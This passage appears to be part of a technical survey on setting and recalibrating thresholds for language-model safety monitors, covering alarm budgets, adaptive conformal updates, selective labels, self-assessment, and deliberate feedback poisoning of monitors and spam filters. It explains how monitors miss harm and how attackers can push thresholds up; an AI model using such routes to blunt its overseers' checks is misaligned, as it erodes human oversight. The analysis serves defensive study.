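Setting a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and landing between 0.75% and 1.25%, requires about 6,400 harmless cases. A 0.1% target requires about 64,000 for the same relative precision. With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, the margin of error is about 63% of the target, so a single reset could leave the true rate between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%. Shire and Kim's near-perfect figures are averages over many resets, and a single reset in practice would be less exact.

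A larger problem is that the stored cases may not resemble what users ask. Tehabsim and colleagues found such a mismatch between a curated collection and real users' prompts, and resetting the threshold on the same collection would repeat it every time. Using fresh harmless prompts from the service would remove the mismatch, but someone would have to confirm that they are harmless.

### Fixing the number of alarms

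Many monitors send their alarms to human reviewers, who can read only a limited number. *QUEST* (2021), a simulator for content-moderation queues, is based on the observation that using reviewers effectively depends on where the thresholds are set. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) reports that software at Meta recalibrates a combined risk score to follow new trends, and that this score helps determine which posts go to human review.

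The plainest way to protect reviewers is an alarm budget, which flags a fixed share b of traffic:

$$
T = Q_{1-b}\big(\{\,s(x) : x \in X\,\}\big)
$$

This is the formula for the harmless reset, except that it uses all recent traffic (X), including harmful requests, instead of only harmless cases (C).

Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day and flags the top 1%. Harmless scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean 3, and both have standard deviation 1. If π is the harmful share, T is the solution of

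$$
(1-\pi)\,[1-\Phi(T)] + \pi\,[1-\Phi(T-3)] = 0.01
$$

The last column of the table shows how many alarms there would be if the service instead held the false-positive rate at 1%, which keeps T at 2.33 and detection at 75% throughout.

| Harmful share | T under the budget | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Detection rate | Alarms if T stays at 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
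| 0.1% | 2.35 | 74 of 100 | 926 | 74% | 1,074 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 628 of 1,000 | 372 | 63% | 1,740 |
| 5% | 3.85 | 994 of 5,000 | 6 | 20% | 4,699 |

On the day with 5,000 harmful requests, the monitor misses about 4,000 of them, compared with 26 on a quiet day. The day still looks excellent to reviewers, because they get the usual 1,000 alarms and more than 99% of them are correct, compared with 7% on a quiet day.

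Even with a better scorer, 1,000 alarms can catch at most 1,000 of the 5,000 harmful requests. The detection rate therefore can't exceed b/π, the ratio of alarms to harmful requests, which is 20% here.

The budget is reasonable when an alarm only puts a request in a queue for reviewers. If they can read only 1,000 alarms, then 4,699 would leave most unread, and it is better to read the highest-scoring ones. This reason doesn't apply when the alarm itself blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model, because software can do that 4,699 times as easily as 1,000 times. A service could block requests automatically at one threshold and use a budget only to choose what people read.

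An operator also can't tell from the number of alarms why it changed. The share of traffic that a monitor flags is (1 − π)f + πd, where f is the false-positive rate and d is the detection rate. Suppose alarms double at the service with 1,079 alarms a day, a 1% false-positive rate and 80% detection. The false-positive rate may have risen to 2.1%, or the number of harmful requests may have risen from 100 to nearly 1,500. Raising T would be sensible in the first case and a bad response in the second, but a budget raises it in both.

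Shire and Kim measured this effect on their probes. They recorded T's rank among the scores of 1,000 unlabeled traffic prompts, 1% of them harmful, and reset T to the same rank after the model update. While the harmful share stayed at 1%, this worked about as well as using stored harmless prompts. When they raised the share to 5% after the update, detection fell from around 40% to between 21% and 23% on one dataset, and from around 70% to 31% or 32% on the other. At a harmful share of 25%, detection was 7% or less in every case.

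The ceiling from the worked example explains most of this. On the first dataset, the probe had been flagging about 1.4% of traffic, of which nearly 1 percentage point was false alarms and 0.4 was harmful prompts. With the threshold at a fixed rank, the probe keeps flagging 1.4% of traffic, so it can catch at most 28% of the harmful prompts once they make up 5% of traffic.

A repair based on traffic can also err in the other direction, by producing too many false positives. Shire and Kim also tried leaving T alone and adjusting the probe's inputs, by recomputing the average and spread of each activation on the new model. The false-positive rate ended between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target when they used prompts that were half harmful, like the probe's training data, but between 5 and 24 times its target when they used traffic that was 1% harmful. This is probably because harmless prompts were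 well below the average of the mixed training data but are close to the average of ordinary traffic, so their scores rise.

### Moving the threshold after each error

A rule can also adjust T one request at a time, according to whether the last decision was wrong. The best-known version is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed for forecasts. A forecasting model gives a range for the next value, and the method tries to keep the share of values that fall outside the range at a target α. After each forecast it updates a setting α<sub>t</sub> that controls the width of the range:

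$$
\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)
$$

Here err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the value fell outside and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the size of the step. An error lowers α<sub>t</sub>, which makes the next range wider. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, write the update directly on a threshold. For a monitor it becomes

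$$
T_{t+1} = T_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)
$$

where e<sub>t</sub> is 1 if request t caused a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. T rises after a false alarm and falls slightly after every other request.

In practice, a service learns of false alarms when users complain. With η and α both at 0.01, the rule is T := T + 0.01(complaint − 0.01). Each complaint raises T by 0.0099 and each request without one lowers it by 0.0001, so T stays level when 1% of requests bring complaints. If 3% of 10,000 requests bring complaints, the 300 complaints raise T by 2.97 and the other 9,700 requests lower it by 0.97, for a net rise of 2.0. On the scale of the alarm-budget example, that would raise T from 2.33 to 4.33 and cut detection from 75% to 9%.

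If every complaint came from a real false alarm, T could never reach 4.33. The monitor flags fewer than one harmless request in 100,000 at that threshold, so complaints would have stopped long before. The danger is complaints that don't fall as T rises, perhaps because users are annoyed by the chatbot's own refusals or because some complain in bad faith. T then rises by another 2.0 with every 10,000 requests and never settles.

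The rule also lowers the threshold, T, when wrongly flagged users don't complain. If only one in ten of them complains, T settles where complaints reach 1% of requests, and by then the monitor wrongly flags about 10% of requests. If complaints would stay below 1% of requests even with every request flagged, T keeps falling.

#### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee is surprisingly strong in one respect. For a stream of n harmless requests with scores between 0 and B, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that

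$$
\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{B+\eta}{\eta\,n}
$$

The average error rate approaches the target for any data, even data chosen by an adversary. Over n updates, the total change in T equals η times the sum of (e<sub>t</sub> − α). If T can't leave a fixed range, that sum is bounded, so the sum divided by n approaches zero as n grows.

T stays in its range because once it is above every possible score, no alarm can go off, so there can be no false alarm to push it higher. Gibbs and Candès use the same step in their proof. If complaints continue regardless of T, this step fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

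The guarantee can also be loose. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.01, the bound after 10,000 requests is 1.01 percentage points. For a 1% target, that allows any average from 0% to about 2%. After a million requests, the bound is about 0.01 percentage points. Larger steps tighten the bound but make T fluctuate more.

The false alarm rate can also vary widely while its average stays on target. One week with no false alarms and one with 2% average out to exactly 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a fixed step, T never settles, even on completely stable data. Given unlimited time, it will repeatedly rise above all harmless scores and fall below them all. The theorem gives no time scale, and with small steps such extremes may be very rare.

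Shrinking the steps over time fixes this on stable data, and T then converges to the right value. But small steps make T slow to respond to late changes, so Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest enlarging the step again after a suspected shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds the condition that the scorer must also converge, which may never happen if the guardrail is retrained often.

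Guarantees for shorter periods are harder to get. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the 2021 method had such a guarantee only if the size of the shift was known, the data followed a particular kind of random process, and nobody refitted the model. The 2022 paper calls these conditions unrealistic and offers a more complicated method that doesn't need them.

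The formula counts only false alarms as errors, so these results don't cover harmful cases, and a monitor can meet its target exactly while missing every attack. An operator could count misses as errors instead, which would lower T after each miss, but operators seldom learn about the harmful requests that got through.

#### Where the feedback comes from

The rule has worked well where the correct answers become known without anyone having to label them. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock price volatility, which can be observed every day. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed method strayed far from its 90% target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive method stayed close. They chose to display four stocks because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

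*Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the costs of AI agents, applied the rule to language-model workloads. A limit computed from short conversations covered 98.8% of cases in long ones, against a target of 90%, so it was rejecting work unnecessarily. Adaptive updates brought coverage back to 90.0%. In that setting the system can measure the true cost when the work is done, but it has no such way to check whether an unflagged request was harmful.

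Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, start from this difficulty and give safety monitors for language models as an example. In their method, software either decides a case alone and gets no feedback on whether it was right, or hands the case to a person or a stronger model and receives the answer. It randomly chooses which cases to hand over, so they represent all the traffic, including requests the monitor would have passed. These answers give a fair estimate of how well each possible threshold would have performed.

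For n cases, the method hands over a share of about n<sup>−1/3</sup> for labeling. With 100,000 requests, that is 2.2%, or about 2,150. The shortfall from the target also shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−1/3</sup>. But if 0.1% of requests are harmful, only about two of those handed over would be, so the labels would provide very little information about detection. The proof also assumes that the whole stream of cases was fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who watch the monitor and change their approach.

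### Choosing the threshold once, with a guarantee

Risk control puts all the statistical effort before release. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate a single threshold on labeled cases and then leave it alone. In terms of harm scores, let k(T) be the number of n harmless calibration cases that the monitor flags at threshold T, and let ε be the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The rule takes the lowest T for which

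$$
\frac{k(T)+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon
$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen case as if the monitor would flag it. With 1,000 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, the monitor may flag at most nine of them at threshold T, while the plain reset would allow ten. With fewer than 99 cases, only a threshold that never raises an alarm qualifies.

This keeps the false-positive rate within ε on average over all possible calibration sets, but the rate can still exceed ε for a particular set. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that keeps the rate within ε for all but a small chosen share of calibration sets, though it misses more. In both versions, the monitor scores an answer as the model writes it, and a score past the threshold at any step raises an alarm for the whole answer.

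In the experiments, the false-positive rate stayed within its limit, but detection rates varied widely. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset when it used a scorer trained for that dataset, but it caught fewer than 80% in conversations where people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, with the general-purpose guardrail Llama Guard as the scorer.

Risk control can bound misses instead of false alarms if the developer has enough labeled harmful cases. This makes it the only one of these rules that can directly maintain the detection rate without user reports. But the labeled cases have to resemble the attacks that come after release, and few developers can guarantee that.

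Every version of the guarantee requires the calibration cases and the deployment cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. New users, new attacks or a new underlying model all break this condition, leaving the developer with a frozen threshold and no guarantee.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested thresholds for checking the tool calls that language models make, such as commands to other software. When the thresholds were frozen, violations of the risk limit grew with the size of the shift. Regular recalibration kept the worst violation rate between 0.1% and 0.5% at every stage. The paper reports its good results on a new test suite only as observations, because the original certificate didn't extend to new data.

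*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which studies models that may decline to decide, suggests preparing for an expected shift in the data by certifying one threshold on ordinary data and another on data that imitates the shift, then applying the stricter one. This gave the fewest violations, although the paper presents the result as an after-the-fact finding that needs confirmation. Caution can also make a model less useful, since a model that declines every case never violates its limit but decides nothing.

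### Choosing what to measure against

An operator could recalibrate T only after detecting a shift. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored set from normal operation. The stored set stays fixed so that the baseline can't drift with the traffic. The alarm caught 87% of the shifts in the experiment, and with the 100-score window it took about 40 requests on average to do so.

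On mixed production traffic, however, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the alarm on representative traffic. The shifted test streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts, so the alarm may have been reacting to more attacks rather than to a weaker classifier. An operator who reset T on current traffic after every such alarm would repeat the problem with the alarm budget.

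Leong also tried to give stored cases more weight when they resembled current traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the program that estimated the resemblance could tell old and new prompts apart perfectly, so it gave every stored case the same minimum weight and the adjustment had no effect. No error message appeared. Compressing the data to 32 numbers per prompt before estimating the resemblance raised measured coverage by up to 33 percentage points on the one type of shift where Leong checked it.

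Some monitors set their own thresholds. *Adaptive NAD* (Yuan, Huang and Wu, 2024) describes a network intrusion detector designed to run without human labels. The detector scores how unusual each network event is, treats events below a threshold as normal, and adds their scores to a fixed-length queue. At regular intervals, it fits a curve to the queued scores and takes a percentile of that curve as the new threshold.

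Yuan and colleagues report false-alarm rates between 0.08% and 1.33% on three public datasets. But the percentile that sets the threshold is calculated from events the detector had already accepted. An attack that scores just below the threshold therefore helps define what counts as normal, and as old scores leave the queue, nothing from outside the system remains to correct that definition.

The risk depends more on the reference cases than on the formula, since the harmless reset and the alarm budget apply the same calculation to different cases. Stored harmless prompts are the safest of the references tested here, because neither a wave of attacks nor complaints can change them. They have to be up to date, and nobody outside the team should be able to add to them. When 1% of the reference set was contaminated, Shire and Kim's reset probes caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

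## Feedback that leaves out what the monitor missed

To measure how much harm a monitor catches, an operator needs harmful cases with correct labels. Stored harmless prompts include no such cases, and a deployed monitor mostly supplies the ones it already catches.

### Labels for flagged cases only

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains it with bail hearings. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. A program trained on the outcomes therefore learns from people whom judges thought safe to release, and testing it on the same records gives little information about its accuracy for the people they kept in jail. The two groups may also differ in ways that the records omit, such as how a defendant behaved in court.

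Reviewers read only the requests that a safety monitor flags, so the requests it passes go unlabeled. User feedback is also unlikely to reveal the harmful ones among them. A toxicology student who gets a refusal may complain, but someone who gets a working phishing email has no reason to report it. The harmful requests that pass are also the hardest for the monitor to detect, so labels on flagged requests can't substitute for labels on these.

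The imagined service with 100,000 requests a day shows how misleading the visible numbers can become. In January, it receives 100 harmful requests a day. By June, it also receives 100 a day of a new kind, and the operator has raised T to halve the false-positive rate. The monitor now catches 72 of the old kind and 18 of the new each day. One in ten wrongly flagged users complains.

| Per day | January | June | Visible to the operator? |
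|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,079 | 589 | Yes |
| Harmful requests confirmed by reviewers | 80 | 90 | Yes |
| False alarms | 999 | 499 | Yes |
| Complaints | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Precision | 7% | 15% | Yes |
| Harmful requests that passed | 20 | 110 | No |
| Detection rate | 80% | 45% | No |

Every visible number has improved. Reviewers even confirm more harmful requests than before, because there is more harm to find.

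Part of this pattern appeared in tests of a monitor for AI agents. The security blogger mbgsec (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for a classifier that judges an agent's actions in two stages. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary traffic, while the full system wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the full system also missed 17% of a set of real "overeager" actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. In live use, an operator would notice the drop in false alarms straight away but might never notice the extra misses.

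Anthropic could measure the miss rate because it had collected 52 known cases. With so few, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 cases, which narrows it to between 0.3% and 0.5%. It also tested the full system on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data, and the system missed 5.7%. Synthetic cases are easy to produce in quantity, but they may be easier to catch than real ones.

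Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample with weights. If reviewers read one in ten requests of some type, each one they read counts as ten. Weighting doesn't work for requests below T, because they have no chance of review and so there are no reviewed examples to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out more generally that standard corrections often fail on selective labels, even when no hidden factors influenced the earlier decisions. It proposes using the consistency of experts' past decisions to fill part of the gap. Most monitors can't use this method directly, because no expert reviewed the requests that passed.

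### How a miss becomes a harmless example

The missing feedback does more damage when the operator retrains the scorer. The obvious source of harmless examples is traffic that raised no alarm, so each miss enters the training set labeled harmless. As in self-training, the scorer then learns from its own labels, which reinforces its mistakes.

In the June example, each day's data contains 100 harmful requests of the new kind. Reviewers confirm 18 as harmful, and the other 82 go into the training set labeled harmless. Suppose the scorer can't distinguish the 18 from the 82, and that it flags a request when it estimates the chance of harm at 50% or more. After retraining, it estimates an 18% chance of harm for requests of this kind, so it flags none of them. The next day's 100 requests then all go into the training set labeled harmless.

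If the first version had caught 60 of the 100, the same procedure would have trained the scorer to estimate that 60% of such requests are harmful, and the retrained version would have flagged them all. In this simple model, the outcome depends on whether the share the monitor catches at first is above or below its flagging threshold. A real scorer doesn't treat all requests of one kind alike, so the change would be less abrupt. But the model may explain why self-training worked for Piet and colleagues while jailbreaks changed slowly, because their detector already recognized most of each week's new material.

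A monitor that flags at a lower estimate can tolerate more error. At a cutoff of 10%, the 18 confirmed cases alone would keep the new kind flagged, at least if harmless requests didn't resemble it. Leaving doubtful cases out of the training set, as SpamAssassin does, also helps with requests that score near the threshold, but not with an attack that the scorer confidently rates as ordinary.

### Labels that arrive late

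In some fields, such as payment fraud, the misses come to light eventually. A customer may call within minutes if the bank blocks a genuine payment, but a cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment that the bank let through until the next statement arrives, and some take months. Until someone disputes the payment, the bank's records list it as legitimate.

This delay makes recent performance look better than it was. Let d be the true detection rate and r the share of missed frauds that customers have reported so far. If the bank correctly identifies every fraud it blocks, the detection rate in its records is

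$$
\frac{d}{d + (1-d)\,r}
$$

If the true rate is 80%, the recorded rate is 100% on the first day, when customers have reported none of the missed frauds (r = 0). It falls to 89% once they have reported half of them, and to 80% once they have reported all of them. A manager who compares last week with last quarter will therefore see an improvement even if the true rate has not changed.

The delay also makes it hard for the operator to decide when to retrain. If it retrains on last week's payments, most of that week's missed fraud will be labeled legitimate. Waiting three months gives more accurate labels, but the fraud in the training set may be out of date by then. A bank can retrain quickly on confirmed fraud and wait longer before it treats any payment as legitimate, but then fraud is overrepresented among the recent examples.

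This problem is worse for language-model guardrails than for banks. A scam victim may go to the police without knowing that a chatbot wrote the messages, and the police may be unable to trace them to a conversation. In that case, r stays close to zero and the recorded detection rate stays close to 100%.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

A second model can supply labels without waiting for anyone to report harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described how Anthropic does this. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, names the kind of harm, gives a priority for human review, notes whether it refused, and explains its assessment in one sentence. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment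 takes little extra computing.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Among high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. The stronger classifier is a prompted language model, so these percentages measure agreement between two models rather than a detection rate.

Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 80, or about 62. It may also catch some of the 20 that the stronger classifier missed, but the comparison would count those as false positives. The true detection rate could therefore be from 62% to 82%. The comparison also counts a harmful conversation that both models miss as a correct decision by both.

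The training examples also came from a model. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng), a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote the assessments that Claude learned to imitate. A second round of training rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to those of Claude Mythos Preview. If the classifier that grades self-assessment has the same blind spots as Claude Mythos Preview, a rising agreement score may mean only that Claude has learned them.

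Even so, self-assessment has an advantage over feedback from alarms because it covers every conversation, including those that other monitors passed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Unlike self-training, it gives those classifiers labels that don't come from their own outputs. It works best where self-assessment and the classifier make different mistakes.

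### OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (November 2026) describes a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The card separates tests on stored data from an evaluation in live use, which mainly measures precision.

OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and find about the same 100. Precision would rise from 10% to 19%, which matches OpenAI's statement that a flag is about twice as likely to be right. That is a large gain for the people who have to look at these images. But the comparison would be the same whether the two tools found 60% of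 the abusive images or 95%.

The results from early partners also measure different things. Reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision only for the highest-scoring images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that also depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. Calculating this detection rate requires cases that someone identified independently of the classifier.

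Testing on stored cases with known labels revealed a failure that precision measured during deployment would not have shown. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on material from past cases. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and note that other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable model cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better.

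Feedback from live use could widen a gap like this. Out of 1,000 abusive images from each group, reviewers would confirm 613 from the group with the lowest detection rate and at least 845 from each of the others. Retraining the classifier on these confirmed flags would add the fewest examples of the children whose abuse it already missed most often. If the operator also treated unflagged images as harmless, the training set would gain 387 mislabeled abusive images from that group and at most 155 from any other.

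Hash matching gives platforms one source of labels that doesn't depend on the classifier. It compares uploads with digital fingerprints of abuse images that people have already verified. An operator could run the classifier on every match and count how many it misses. This would test the classifier only on known images, though, and its main purpose is to find new ones.

### Reading a random sample of what passed

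The direct way to address selective labels is to have people review a random sample of the traffic that raised no alarm. Every request then has some chance of review, and misses appear in the sample in proportion to how often they occur in that traffic.

The amount of review needed depends on how rare harm is. In January, the imagined service passes 98,921 requests a day, of which 20 are harmful. The planning rule that Berlin uses for false alarms also applies to misses. Under that rule, reviewers would have to read about 317,000 unflagged requests to estimate the number of misses to within 25%. At a minute each, that is nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

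Small audits take little work, but a clean result from one is weak evidence that the monitor catches most harmful requests. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 unflagged requests and find nothing harmful. By the statistical "rule of three", we can be 95% confident that the true share of harmful requests among unflagged ones is below 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.3%. On this service, that would still allow nearly 300 misses a day. With 80 harmful requests caught, the detection rate could be as low as 21%.

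Noticing a collapse in the detection rate takes far less reading than measuring the rate precisely. A sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would contain two misses on average in January and 11 in June. If the operator investigates whenever reviewers find six or more misses, the audit would catch the June decline 96% of the time and raise a false alarm in less than 2% of audits in a month like January. Reading the sample would take about 170 hours, roughly a month's work for one person.

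Reviewers can also concentrate on requests that score just below T. Under the bell-curve assumption from the first section, about 8,250 unflagged requests score within one standard deviation of T, and they include about 17 of January's 20 misses. In that band, one request in 490 is a miss, compared with one in 4,950 across all unflagged traffic.

An audit restricted to that band would overlook new attacks that the scorer rates as ordinary, so some reading has to cover the rest. Say reviewers read 10% of the requests near T and 0.5% of the others. Each request they read then represents 1/p requests, where p is its chance of selection, and the estimated number of misses is

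$$
\hat{M} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{misses found}} \frac{1}{p_i}
$$

Each miss found near T adds 10 to the estimate, and each miss found among the low-scoring requests adds 200. The estimate is right on average, but a single one of those low-scoring misses can change it greatly. Operators would do better to investigate such a miss than to treat it as a statistic.

A second model can reduce reviewers' work further by reading everything and passing suspicious requests to people. Reviewers should still read some requests that both models passed, because only those can reveal a blind spot the models share. The sample also has to come from all traffic, not only the monitor's log, because a monitor's statistics include neither alarms nor misses from traffic that never reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to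 April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

Audits also intrude on privacy, since most of the people whose conversations reviewers read have done nothing wrong. That gives operators another reason to prefer small samples, even though small samples can falsely reassure them.

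### Trusting a learned rule as evidence builds

Audits add labels. LiSA, the guardrail that turns users' reports into written rules, limits how much a few labels can change. Kim and colleagues let a broad rule influence decisions only after enough reports support it. The guardrail counts s reports that agree with the rule and c that contradict it. It starts from the assumption that any accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and after the reports it takes a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy:

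$$
\mathrm{Conf} = Q_{0.05}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\;1+c)\big)
$$

Beta is the probability distribution for the rule's true accuracy given the reports, and Q<sub>0.05</sub> is the value that the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. With no contradictions, the formula reduces to 0.05<sup>1/(s+1)</sup>. By default, the guardrail uses a rule once this lower bound reaches 0.55.

| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Lower bound | Rule in use? |
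|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0.53 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0.76 | Yes |

A rule with one supporting report and a rule with ten can both be 100% correct so far, but their bounds are very different. The formal guarantee is weak at the default setting, where it caps a rule's expected error at 1 − 0.55 + 0.05, or 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Under the formula's assumptions, a rule that has just passed with five clean reports would have an expected error of about 14%.

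LiSA also writes narrower rules where similar cases have different correct answers. Sharing information with a coworker may be fine for routine coordination but wrong when it concerns a client's insurance. If one broad rule covers 10% of traffic and 30% of those cases should get the opposite verdict, the rule is wrong on at least 3% of all traffic, however it is worded. The narrow rules skip the evidence test because Kim and colleagues want the guardrail to have information about the conflict early. The guardrail's prompt includes these rules with their counts.

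#### Results with wrong reports

Kim and colleagues simulated deployment on two privacy benchmarks and on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents. The guardrail judged 50 or 60 cases a day for five to ten days. After each day it received the correct label for every case it had got wrong, and the researchers tested it on separate cases. In some runs they flipped a share of the reported labels at random. The table gives final F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the three benchmarks:

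| Method | Correct reports | 20% of reports flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Synapse, which looks up similar past cases | 89.1 | 86.3 |
| ReasoningBank, which writes broad rules and uses them at once | 93.6 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 91.7 |

A broad rule applies a lesson to many later cases, even when the lesson is wrong. ReasoningBank gained more than Synapse from correct reports and lost more when some were wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA without its evidence test scored 85.4, while a version that used only the share of correct reports scored 88.3. When all the reports were correct, removing the test lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the test's benefit comes from handling bad feedback.

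The test is less strict in practice than the table of bounds suggests. At the end of each day, a language model reads all of that day's reports and writes up to three rules. When a rule is created, every correction from that day with the same verdict counts as a supporting report, whatever its subject. If eight reports have the verdict "allow" and one has "refuse", a new "allow" rule starts with a bound of 0.61 and can take effect the next day. Those eight reports may concern eight different subjects, and none of them is a test of the rule on a new case.

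Random flips are also much easier to withstand than deliberate false reports. If one report in five is wrong at random, the chance that five in a row are all wrong is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about one in 3,000, but a person who wants a bad rule accepted can send five matching false reports.

#### Reports that nobody sends

The simulation also assumes, optimistically, that the guardrail receives feedback on all its errors, including every harmful action it allowed. This assumption matters more for ordinary use, because someone who talks a deployed agent into a harmful task won't report the success. Privacy leaks may come out if the affected person notices, but often nobody notices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that live reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong, and that the evidence a rule collects depends partly on earlier decisions about which rules to use.

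Missing reports would bias LiSA's rules toward allowing requests. When a "refuse" rule is wrong, the people it blocks complain and its bound falls, but a wrong "allow" rule keeps its high bound because nobody complains about the harmful requests it lets through. LiSA would also write fewer narrow rules. It writes them only where it has reports for both verdicts, and a mixed group of cases looks uniformly safe if nobody reports the misses.

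LiSA lets an operator set a higher bar for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules, although Kim and colleagues did not show that this controls the balance between the two kinds of error. At a bar of 0.8, an "allow" rule would need 13 supporting reports with no contradictions. A higher bar delays a bad rule but can't remove one that has already passed, because removal requires contradictions that no user will supply. The operator could get them by having reviewers read a random sample of the requests that each "allow" rule let through. There are far fewer of these requests than there are in all unflagged traffic.

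## False reports and planted examples

Missing feedback can mislead a monitor even when every report is honest, but some people also poison the feedback on purpose. Spammers, for example, try to make the monitor miss harm, which security researchers call an integrity attack. Other people try to make it block harmless use, which is called an availability attack. They may want to silence a critic, hurt a competitor or make the monitor such a nuisance that its operator turns it off.

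### From false alarms to misses

Blocking harmless use can also lead to misses, because an operator with too many false alarms will usually raise the threshold T. Huang, Chang and colleagues point out in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that nobody can deploy a classifier with a high false-positive rate, so the defender may have to accept a lower detection rate to reduce false positives.

Suppose the imagined service with 100,000 requests a day receives poisoned feedback that makes harmless requests look a little more suspicious, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. The operator then raises T until the rate is back at 1%. The table shows the size of the effect, assuming bell-curve scores, as before, and no change in the scores of harmful requests.

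| | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Harmful requests caught | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoning | 1% | 999 | 80 | 20 |
| After the poisoning | 5% | 4,995 | 80 | 20 |
| After the operator raises T | 1% | 999 | 56 | 44 |

The number of misses has more than doubled, even though the attacker never trained the monitor to treat anything harmful as safe. If the poisoning had raised the harmful scores by the same amount, raising T would have undone all the damage.

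An automatic rule can make the same mistake without a human decision. Even resetting the threshold T using stored harmless cases doesn't protect against a poisoned scorer. If retraining raises the scores of those cases, the reset raises T to match, so the false-positive rate stays on target while detection falls. An alarm budget also raises T, to keep the number of alarms constant.

### Poisoning a spam filter

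The best-known early demonstration dates from 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns which words are typical of spam. It gives each word w a raw score between 0 and 1:

$$
P_S(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}
$$

Here s(w) is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word, and h(w) is the share of legitimate emails that do. The filter moves the scores of rare words toward a preset value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into one score for the message. By default, it labels messages that score up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

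Nelson and colleagues imagined an organization that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can send mail with any text but has little control over the headers. The attack emails always enter the training data correctly labeled as spam, so checking the labels would not expose the attack. They do harm because they are full of words that people use in ordinary mail.

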